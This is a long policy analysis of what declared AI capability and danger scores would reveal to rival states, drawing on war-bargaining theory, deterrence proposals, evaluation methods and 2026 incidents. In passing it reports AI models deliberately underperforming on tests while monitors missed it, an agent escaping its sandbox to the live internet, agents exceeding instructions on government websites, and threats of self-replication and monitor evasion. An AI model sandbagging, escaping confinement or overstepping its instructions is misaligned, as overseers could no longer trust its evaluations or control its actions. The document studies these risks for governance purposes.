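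Biology scores also diverge from general ability and from each other. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest result SecureBio had recorded. But on 96 questions about very rare expert knowledge, it scored 53%, below three earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 (56%), GPT-5.4 (57%) and GPT-5.2 Pro (63%). The older models refused about 16% of the questions, and SecureBio left those out, which may have raised their scores. Still, nobody would have predicted this order from a general index, on which GPT-5.5 is well ahead of GPT-5.2.

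Biology scores may keep diverging from general capability scores. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that most capabilities are likely to emerge less evenly than cyber, where whole operations happen online and training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. The argument that dangerous-capability scores are redundant is probably strongest for cyber, because the software tests in a general index already require many of the same skills.

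Developers can also deliberately separate the two scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a method of making a model forget hazardous knowledge, which lowered scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy while largely preserving general ability. A general capability index would hardly change, so a state could not use one to show that it had treated its models this way. The review warns, however, that a lower score on the proxy doesn't prove the knowledge is permanently gone.

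An index is an even worse guide to how a model tends to behave. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' ratings on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability, with its own measure of how safely they tend to act. The correlation was about 0.10, so the ratings explained only about 1% of the variation in safety. This matters most for autonomy, where the danger depends both on whether a model could copy itself or evade its monitors and on whether it would.

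### Systems built only for biology

Some AI systems learn from DNA or protein data instead of text. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, and ProteinMPNN proposes protein sequences that should fold into a given shape. Biologists use both for medicine and basic research, but similar systems could also help a skilled person design something harmful.

A general index cannot sensibly score specialised biological models. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. A protein model that cannot read exam questions would get no score at all, because Epoch's index requires results on several tests and the model would have none in mathematics or programming. A state could therefore truthfully declare the index of every language model in the country and reveal nothing about its most capable biological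 system.

At least one developer already assesses biological models and language models separately. Its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets a capability threshold for helping to design new biological weapons. To judge how close its models are to that threshold, the developer compares models trained on DNA, protein and chemical data with emerging research, and gives its language models question-and-answer tests such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A correlation between the two sets of results would mean little, because no model is assessed both ways.

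The danger scores for biological systems are also immature. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, some tests based on genetic sequences can be solved from simple statistics, such as the length of a sequence or the proportions of its chemical letters, so a system could score well without understanding biology. The same test might be meaningful for one model but trivial for another. The declaration that best covers these systems might therefore still overstate what they can do.

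The redundancy argument is stronger when general models operate the specialised ones. A person without training cannot easily use a protein-design program, but a language model may be able to run it for them. SecureBio tests this with nine tasks, from planning a design to checking the result. In April, GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other leading models once SecureBio accounted for refusals, but it refused so often that few conclusions are possible. If general models become the usual way to operate biological software, their general ability will limit what novices can do with it, but not what experts can do, since experts can run the software themselves.

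### Danger scores inside general indices

A general capability index may include the danger score it is supposed to predict. Cyber is one of the five equally weighted fields in the index CAISI used to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. If an index were a plain average of five uncorrelated fields that varied equally, it would still correlate with each field at 1/√5, or about 0.45. Part of any correlation between CAISI's overall and cyber scores therefore arises because the cyber tests count toward both. The same effect helps explain why Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between its index and the tests that make it up, a figure it calls unsurprising.

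It also means that a country's "general" score can rise when its models have improved only at hacking. In a plain average of the five fields, a gain of 200 CAISI points in cyber alone, enough to triple the odds of success there, would add 40 points overall, which would look like a modest improvement in every field. A government that wanted the two figures to carry separate information would have to take the cyber tests out of the index before declaring it. Doing the same for automated AI research would remove much of the evidence about that danger, since developers such as Anthropic already use a general index to judge it.

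Epoch AI offers separate indices for mathematics, software and cyber. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. A model can have a cyber index and no general one. But Epoch scales every specialised index to match the general one, so a reader cannot tell from them whether hacking ability is growing faster than ability as a whole. The cyber index also leans towards building exploits, which most of its roughly fifteen tests measure.

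## What each score tells a rival about military balance

Governments sometimes fight wars or start arms races because they have misjudged a rival's strength. The main military argument for declaring a general capability index is that, if it shows how strong each side's AI is, exchanging indices should make such mistakes less likely. The argument works only if the rival believes the number and the number reflects military strength, and both conditions are doubtful. Even an accurate, well-understood index could do harm, since a government that learns it is falling behind may act before the gap grows.

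### How a misjudgment can lead to war

War is costly for both sides, so in principle they should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational governments from finding one. In his example, two states are dividing something worth $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. A state that is certain of winning expects $80 from a war. If both are certain of winning, each will demand at least $80 of the $100, so they cannot agree on a settlement.

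Smaller mistakes can have the same effect. If both states think the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting, and both would prefer any split between 30–70 and 70–30 to fighting. If each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects $55, and no split gives both that much. With these costs, a settlement is possible only if the two estimates add up to 140% or less. If exchanging information lowered both estimates from 75% to 65%, a settlement would be possible, though not guaranteed.

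Fearon argues that rational governments can disagree about their chances in a war only if each knows something the other does not. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own army. The Russians refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

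Governments have a lot of private information about their AI. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies Fearon's theory to AI, satellite images allow a fair estimate of a rival's data-centre capacity but reveal little about the abilities of the models running there. American officials learned this in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 after spending much less money and using much less infrastructure than American developers. Senior policymakers in two administrations said they were surprised, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A declared index could have provided the missing information about the model's abilities.

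*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, opens with a general case for openness. Kreps expects the greatest danger in the uncertain years before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as AI that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. She compares this period to 1945–1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that governments would be less likely to assume the worst if they could at least see each other's published evaluations and the scale of each other's computing.

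Fearon also argued that analysts with the same facts can disagree about how a war would go, because wars are complicated. He suspected that such disagreement might matter more than secrecy. He knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took a rival's firmness as a sign that it was militarily stronger than they had thought. Two ministries could therefore agree on a rival's index and still disagree about how much the rival's AI would help it in a war.

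### Would the rival believe it?

Japan could not have solved its problem in 1904 by telling the Russians how good its army was. They had no reason to believe such a claim, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Fearon proved the first point more generally. In his model, the other side learns nothing from an announcement that involves no sacrifice or risk, because every state, weak or strong, will announce whatever gets it the best treatment. The other side learns something only from a signal that a weaker state would be unable or unwilling to send.

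Shoker, Reddie and colleagues argued in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (2024) that without testing, states could bluff about their AI or play it down. They proposed exchanging evaluation results so that governments could start from shared evidence. Testing makes bluffing harder, at least if the rival chooses the questions. A state without a strong model could not correctly answer hard questions it had never seen, unless it secretly used human experts.

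Faking weakness is much easier than faking strength, because a government could tell its model to underperform, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-6 Astra. A high score on a rival's own questions would therefore be fairly convincing, while a low score would prove little.

States have reasons both to overstate and to understate their strength. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same aircraft past a parade more than once to make its fleet look larger. With advanced AI, however, AI Frontiers expects states to understate their progress so that rivals will not try to sabotage it. If that is right, the most common lie would also be the hardest to catch, so a defence ministry should barely lower its estimate of a secretive rival that declares a low index.

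The United States and China would also learn different amounts from an exchange. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that American projects probably won't be secure enough to stop China from following their technical progress. An American declaration might therefore tell China little that it didn't already know. The United States probably finds it harder to get inside Chinese laboratories, but Chinese companies release many of their best models openly. CAISI estimated without a declaration that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. A Chinese declaration would therefore help the United States mainly with unreleased models.

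### Why equal indices can hide unequal strength

An index measures how well one copy of a model does on a set of tests. A state that can run a million copies at once has a very different tool from a state that can run a thousand, even if the models are identical. Most of the difference comes from computing power, which the index does not measure.

Three invented states, Arvia, Bornia and Calda, each spend a month trying to break into the same well-defended network. Every attempt uses the same amount of computing, so the number of attempts depends on how many chips a state can spare. Arvia and Bornia have equally good models. Calda has a weaker model but many more chips.

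| State | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts in the month | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvia | 1% | 100 | 63% |
| Bornia | 1% | 10 | 10% |
| Calda | 0.3% | 1,000 | 95% |

Arvia and Bornia would declare the same index and Calda would declare a lower one, yet Calda is the most likely to get in. The example assumes that attempts are independent, which overstates Calda's chances. METR found that a model often fails the same task every time, in which case running more copies doesn't help. More computing power can make up for a weaker model only on tasks that the model sometimes completes.

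Brundage, writing in the same collection as Kreps, thinks computing power will matter more than differences between models. He argues that leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled state attackers from stealing their work, so other countries will stay close behind the leader, limited mainly by the computing power they have for adapting and running AI. On this view, two countries' capability indices could converge through theft or imitation while their usable strength stayed far apart.

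A rival would learn more from an index if it came with a figure for computing power. Satellites already supply part of that figure, but they do not show what the chips are for. AI Frontiers gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud-computing service.

Armed forces also need data that general tests don't cover, such as recordings of submarines or radar images of foreign aircraft, and they have to change how they work. Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a new way of fighting spreads slowly if it is expensive and requires armed forces to reorganise. Many navies understood the value of aircraft carriers, but few learned to operate them well.

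CJADC2, the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors and commanders across all its services, shows how separate integrating AI into a military is from building models. AI is supposed to organise and analyse the incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that the US Government Accountability Office recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments and measure its progress. A foreign ministry is unlikely to infer the Pentagon's integration of AI from a test score if the Pentagon itself needed advice on how to measure it.

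RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes a long competition in which the spread of AI through a country matters more than who reaches AGI first. In an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon agrees that use lags behind invention. An AI might design a brilliant drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of small questions about production and training. He suspects that AGI may bring the largest military gains to whichever country uses it to make its defence industry far more efficient. Doing so would depend more on the quality of the country's government than on the AI.

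Fearon goes further and argues that even a large lead in AI would change little between nuclear powers. North Korea has a tiny economy but is still quite safe from invasion, because it could destroy cities in return. To escape the threat of retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that eliminated every enemy weapon or an almost perfect defence. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, without rehearsal. The other side could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. Fearon expects AI to matter in fights over less vital territory, and he mentions a possible Chinese attempt to knock out American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

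Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) disagree about the most advanced AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, they argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon's argument seems stronger for any AI whose abilities can be described today, because it rests on the difficulty of coordinating untested hardware rather than on a lack of clever ideas. A general index would not settle the question, because nobody knows which score, if any, would mean a state could undermine deterrence.

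### What the danger scores add

Cyber scores come closest to measuring a weapon, because a model that breaks into a simulated company network is doing much of what an attacker would do. Such a model also faces fewer obstacles to military adoption, since a small team can use it without new factories or a reorganised army.

Such work may need few people and little time or money. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, that its model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a method for making digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or software update. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys, which engineers usually measure in bits.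 Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength of a 128-bit key would make it about 18 billion billion times easier to break. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

HAWK was not in use, and its designers withdrew it the next day. But an intelligence agency that found a similar flaw in a widely used signature method could keep it secret and forge an opponent's software updates. This would give its state a military advantage even without more chips or soldiers than its rival.

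The case also shows that a cyber score can miss an offensive ability. Most cyber tests consist of hacking tasks, whereas the attack on HAWK was closer to research mathematics. A rival might have learned more about this ability from the mathematics tests in a general index. But a general index can badly mislead a rival about ordinary hacking ability, as the case of Kimi K3 showed.

Even an accurate cyber score does not show who would win a war. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws, and Fearon thinks the effects might roughly cancel if both sides had it. He also expects damage to command networks to be temporary, so an attacker would have to follow it quickly with conventional force. Mutual hacking might even discourage war slightly, because neither side could trust its own systems enough to launch a complex operation. The dangerous case is a large gap, in which one state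 can disable the other's communications while protecting its own, though Fearon does not know whether this is realistic. A rival would therefore learn more by comparing the two countries' cyber scores than from either score alone.

A rival can learn much less about the balance between states from biology scores. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have renounced such weapons, and a state that cheated would face retaliation and have to protect its own population. Fearon worries more about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents, though he does not rule out that AI could help design pathogens aimed at particular populations. Human genetic variety would probably make this difficult.

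A rival would also learn little about military balance from several of these tests, because they measure whether a model helps a novice, and a government with trained virologists does not need that help. The rival would learn somewhat more from a score for helping experts create a new kind of pathogen, especially if it already suspected a secret programme like the Soviet one. But that score would still be evidence about the programme rather than the balance of forces.

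Autonomy scores measure either self-replication or the ability to automate AI research. A rival learns almost nothing about military balance from a self-replication score, because a model that escapes is no longer a reliable tool for the state that built it. From a score for automating AI research, a rival may learn a great deal about the future balance but little about the present one. A model that can fix bugs in training runs doesn't make an army stronger today, but it may help the country that owns it improve its AI faster next year.

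Suppose one country is eight months ahead and both are progressing at the same pace. If automation then doubles the leader's pace, the leader will be 20 months ahead a year later, measured at the follower's pace. Hendrycks and Khoja call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion" and consider it the most plausible route to AI dominance, because the resulting lead could keep growing. The follower could narrow the gap by automating its own research or stealing the leader's results. But it might be limited by its computing power, since automated researchers need chips to operate and to run experiments.

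### When a declared lead makes matters worse

Better information can prevent wars that start from a disagreement about strength, but it does not remove another cause of war that Fearon identified. A rising state cannot commit itself to limiting its demands once it is strong. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now, even if both agree exactly on how strong each is and will become. Fearon stresses that the declining state may fight to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack.

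His model gives a condition for this. State A's chance of winning a war is p₁ this year and will be p₂ from next year on. Declining state B gains by attacking now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here δ is how much B values next year compared with this year, and c is B's cost of war as a multiple of the yearly value of everything in dispute. Suppose that p₁ is 50% and δ is 0.9. If B expects A's chances to rise to 55%, the left side is slightly negative and B never gains by attacking. If B expects 60%, it gains by attacking unless the war would cost it more than four times that yearly value. At 70%, the threshold is thirteen times the yearly value.

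A declaration could therefore do harm even if it were completely true. A government that had expected its rival's odds to reach 55% might learn from a steep rise in declared scores that 60% was more likely, and war would begin to look rational when it had not before. The numbers depend on the model's assumption of a single jump in power, but the direction of the effect does not. The incentive to attack depends on how far the government expects the balance to shift, so it would have no such reason to attack if the two countries' scores rose in parallel and the gap in military strength stayed constant.

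Open war between nuclear powers would be so destructive that this condition would rarely hold. Sabotage is less dangerous, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will use it against any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. The means would range from covert sabotage to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bombing data centres. Each side would know that its bid for dominance would probably fail, so neither would make one.

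A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a state that planned to sabotage a rival's AI project would have to strike before the project succeeded, so it would need to know how close the rival was. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the trigger. A believable score well below that level would remove a reason to sabotage the project, while a score near it might provoke an attack.

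Most critics doubt that states could see enough of each other's projects. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, lists unclear red lines, limited visibility and the difficulty of proving who carried out an attack among its reasons. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also objects that nobody could monitor the proposed red lines. AI Frontiers describes how uncertainty could lead to a first strike, since each side has a reason to attack first if it fears that the other is about to attack its laboratories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) adds that security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to look in and interfere.

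Declared scores could give rivals some visibility into each other's AI projects, and they might be safer than spying. But if states hid and protected their projects well, deterrence could become more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if laboratories became very resistant to sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted their strategy. They also argue that a deterrent doesn't need a precise trigger. American generals have suggested, without specifying a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. They add that in most projections, rivals would have months or years to act between the start of automated research and superintelligence.

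The reply is persuasive about races in general, but it makes a general index seem a poor choice to declare. No index value marks the point at which AI takes over its own development. A rising index could reflect ordinary progress, new chips or a few well-chosen tests, and a nervous rival might take any of these as a sign that this point is near. A score for automating AI research would be much closer to what the rival fears, but developers most want to keep the evidence for that score confidential.

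A declared lead could also speed up a race without provoking any attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race to AGI with a nuclear stand-off in a formal model. In the nuclear case, a state strikes first only if the gain from success exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of striking, π the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal and D the damage from retaliation. With I at 1, D at 100 and π at 0.1, the gain must exceed 910. If the damage doubles to 200, it must exceed 1,810. Fear of disaster therefore holds the state back. In the race to AGI, however, D drops out of the condition, because a state that waits does not make a catastrophe any less likely when its rival presses on.

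In that model, the danger of the technology would not make a government slow down if it learned it was behind. The result assumes that waiting has no effect on the rival, and it would change under an agreement that restrained both sides. Without such an agreement, telling a competitor that it is behind would probably do more to speed it up than to make it careful.

How strongly a government reacts to a rival's score depends on how much it thinks a lead is worth. An article in Lawfare argues that technical leads have usually brought only temporary advantages, because other countries that could copy the weapons soon did, and that AI will spread even faster. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) accordingly advise the United States to make itself resilient instead of concentrating on winning the race. A government that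 accepted this view could respond calmly to a rival's higher index.

Mueller's essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues emphasises that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever it can really do. A general capability index encourages leaders to believe that AI power is a single quantity and that the country with the higher score is winning. Scores for specific dangerous capabilities are less likely to give that impression, although a cyber score can give a rival better reason for alarm.

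## What each score can do to reassure others about catastrophic risk

Outsiders might misuse a country's AI, spies might steal a model, or the AI might escape its developers' control. A rival would need different information about each of these dangers, and a test score supplies only part of it.

### What a rival would need to know

The risk of misuse depends on what outsiders can get a model to do. A foreign government would want to know how much the strongest model on sale would help an attacker, who can use that model, and how well its safeguards withstand attempts to break them. An unreleased model matters much less for this risk because a terrorist has no access to it.

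Theft changes that, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, can run the model without the filters on the developer's servers. The rival would therefore need to know the abilities of the strongest model in the country, released or not, and how well its developer protects the weights. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without those filters.

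The damage would also be hard to undo. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett concludes that nobody yet knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone. A country that trained a dangerous model and then deleted it could therefore still fail to reassure its rivals.

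Security against theft is rated on its own scale, separate from test scores. RAND defines five levels, and the upper two concern attacks by states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no company had reached even the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs. Developers have probably improved since then, but a rival would want to know by how much.

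To judge the risk of loss of control, the rival would want to know whether a model could copy itself or evade its monitors, whether it tends to act against instructions, and what would stop it if it tried. Only the first is a capability. Barnett expects that some models able to copy themselves could spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm. Unlike misuse by the public, loss of control can occur while the model is still inside the laboratory.

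### The inability argument

A low score can reassure others through what safety researchers call an inability argument. If a model fails at a task that any model capable of causing a given catastrophic harm could do, it cannot cause that harm, just as someone who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel.

A low dangerous-capability score is reassuring only if three conditions hold. The test must be no harder than causing the harm, because a model could fail a harder test and still be capable of it. The testers must have got the best performance they could from the model. And the model must not have held back, whether on its own initiative or because someone told it to.

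A made-up example shows how much each condition matters. A ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that a foreign model could help cause a catastrophe. A harmless model would pass a certain test 30% of the time. The last two columns give the ministry's estimate of the catastrophic risk after it learns the result.

| If the model is dangerous, its chance of passing | Estimate after a fail | Estimate after a pass |
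|---|---|---|
| 95% (good test, good elicitation) | 2% | 44% |
| 60% (weak elicitation) | 12.5% | 33% |
| 30% (the model holds back) | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, a fail makes the ministry nearly certain that the model is harmless, while a pass leaves it worried but unsure. In the last row, a dangerous model passes no more often than a harmless one, so the ministry learns nothing from either result.

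METR has also based an inability argument on a general measure. In late 2025 it assessed OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can obtain and keep the resources to run independently of people. It measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It then projected OpenAI's trend six months ahead, using the high end of its uncertainty and allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had used equally capable models internally about two months before release. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even 20 hours too short for either danger, partly because agents do worse in messy real settings than on tests. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

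METR checked each condition. To see whether its tasks had become too easy, it calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task. The horizon was about ten hours, so the suite could still measure a much stronger model. To check elicitation, METR tried other supporting software, which seemed to do worse, and allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, which helped only modestly beyond five million. It also read the model's reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance, but called this evidence weak.

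METR did not verify some of the conditions and assumed that OpenAI's statements about them were true. OpenAI said that it had not suppressed relevant abilities, had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the published report. Two organisations that work together regularly may accept these terms, but a rival government would have to take a foreign company's word on the points it most doubts.

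The safety margin was also smaller than it looked. By early March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had come close to the ceiling METR meant as a worst case for OpenAI. The conclusion about danger has held up better, since METR estimated only a doubled pace of progress at Anthropic in October. That is a different measure, but it suggests nothing like a tenfold speed-up of researchers.

By late 2026 the first condition had become hard to meet. A useful test must be easier than causing the harm but too hard for the model, and fewer such tests are possible as models get closer to being able to cause the harm. Tests of hacking and of helping novices with biology are largely saturated, so the argument now holds mainly for two harder abilities: helping experts invent a new biological weapon and replacing AI researchers altogether.

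Even in biology, interpreting a dangerous-capability score depends on judgment. In Anthropic's November exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of the 16 people working on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) thought they could not have finished it in time without the model, but graders rated the feasibility of the plans as low. Mowshowitz doubted that this method would give warning before someone finds a way around the models' weaknesses.

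The other two conditions are no better met. OpenAI treats its results for Astra only as a lower bound, and its monitors missed the model's deliberate underperformance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but lists as limitations that they may have more covert ability than the company believes and may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Reading a model's reasoning, one of METR's checks in 2025, is not a complete answer either. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

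Low dangerous-capability scores can still partly reassure a developer about its strongest models, in a couple of fields. They can hardly reassure a rival government, which cannot rule out that somebody told the model to fail the tests. Low scores are much more convincing for older or smaller models, because a rival that doubted them could compare those models with similar ones it can run itself.

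### One model under two names

A high score is a warning, and only evidence about safeguards can make it reassuring. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. A declaration of the underlying model's capability would give one score for both, although a criminal using Fable and a vetted laboratory using Mythos can do very different things.

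Test results for the two versions also differ. In June Anthropic reported that their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, got broadly comparable scores on tests that did not trigger Fable's classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. On tests that did, Fable scored about as well as the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A foreign laboratory that tested Fable's hacking skill through an ordinary account would therefore have got a score like an older model's, and might have underestimated the best model in the United States.

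Fable's score is the better guide to the risk of misuse by the public, while Mythos's is the better guide to the capabilities a thief would get by stealing the model. The distinction matters little for loss of control. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5, because they are the same model, and a filter on users' requests does not change what the model tends to do by itself.

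Better safeguards can also reduce risk while capability rises. Anthropic at first judged its Mythos-class model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, and gave access to only a handful of organisations. It released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). That version was more capable than anything Anthropic had released before, so a reader who saw only the scores would have thought the danger had grown. Anthropic argued that better safeguards had made release acceptable.

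SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic tested such safeguards by attacking its own classifiers and then offering outsiders rewards for breaking them. In more than 1,000 hours of trying, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards generally. This is another inability argument, so it holds only if the testers were as skilled and patient as real attackers. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more than 1,000 hours, which is about six months' work for one person. But because Fable is on sale, a rival can also test its safeguards without anyone's permission, whereas it cannot check the scores of a secret model.

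Safeguards also change faster than models. In August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests, though it still barred work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The underlying model was no more capable afterwards. If a state declared its safeguards once a year, as members of the Biological Weapons Convention declare their laboratories, its declaration would soon be out of date.

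### What "threshold not reached" tells a reader

A score records how a model did on a test. A state that declares that no model in the country has reached a capability threshold is also relying on a definition of danger and on somebody's judgment about whether the test results meet it.

A threshold also commits the developer to act when a model reaches it, which a test score alone does not do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal group of leaders recommends what to do, management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In August 2026 the company placed the unreleased Astra at Critical for cybersecurity. Its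 framework had committed it to pausing development at that point, and it announced that it had paused some work for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

A verdict of "reached" or "not reached" doesn't show how far a model is from the threshold. "Not reached" covers both a model far below it and one that is nearly there. Anthropic decided in September that Mythos 5.1 was below its higher biology threshold but expressed some uncertainty about the decision in its *System Card* (2026), which a bare declaration would leave out. "Reached" is just as ambiguous, since it may mean only that the developer could not rule out the ability.

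People can also disagree about the same evidence. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz rejected this decision because METR had published its estimate of a doubled pace only days earlier. They disagreed about what counts as dramatic acceleration, which a further test would not have settled.

AI developers revise the thresholds they use to judge dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's August risk report changed the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI was rewriting safety rules that mostly dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two declarations of "not reached", one in spring and one in autumn, might therefore refer to different standards.

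The EU has similar rules. Its AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Developers that sign the code must define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached, and report to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shows how the company's practice fits the code and a Californian law, covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

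The code gives different companies the same list of dangers, which rival governments don't have. But each company still sets its own thresholds, and the reports go to a regulator. OpenAI also applies these assessments mainly to models it has released, and to models in internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from evading human oversight. A rival worried about unreleased models would therefore get the least information about them.

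Still, a shared threshold would have two advantages over a score. It is directly about what frightened neighbouring states want to know, which is whether the model could help cause a particular disaster, and it can stay the same when testers replace a saturated test.

### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached the live internet, although OpenAI had meant it to work only with a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

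Both assumptions concern the model's surroundings. A capability score would have been the same on 19 September as on 21 September, but between those dates OpenAI's view of the risk changed enough for it to stop work. Capability played some part, since a much weaker agent might never have found the gap. Tests of whether Astra could break out of confinement had pointed to this type of danger, but they could not have revealed the gap in this particular network.

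Other incidents needed hardly any capability. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that, over the summer, OpenAI agents searching American government websites went beyond their instructions. One group found developers' access keys for Department of Education data, though it gathered only public information. Another took information that the Securities and Exchange Commission had already published and posted it elsewhere. Any chatbot with a web browser could repost public information. The problem was that nobody had asked the agents to do it, and a test of hacking skill does not measure whether agents stay within their instructions.

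Tests designed to detect such behaviour can also miss it. In July OpenAI paused access to a model it had trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways that pre-release evaluations had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in its June system card for Mythos 5 but raised the rating to low in September because of incidents, not test scores.

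The two companies also made different decisions despite having similarly capable models. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it did not need one as long as its safeguards held, The Next Web reported. Anthropic may have had better safeguards, or it may have been overconfident. A foreign government could not have told which from the models' scores, and would have had to examine the safeguards.

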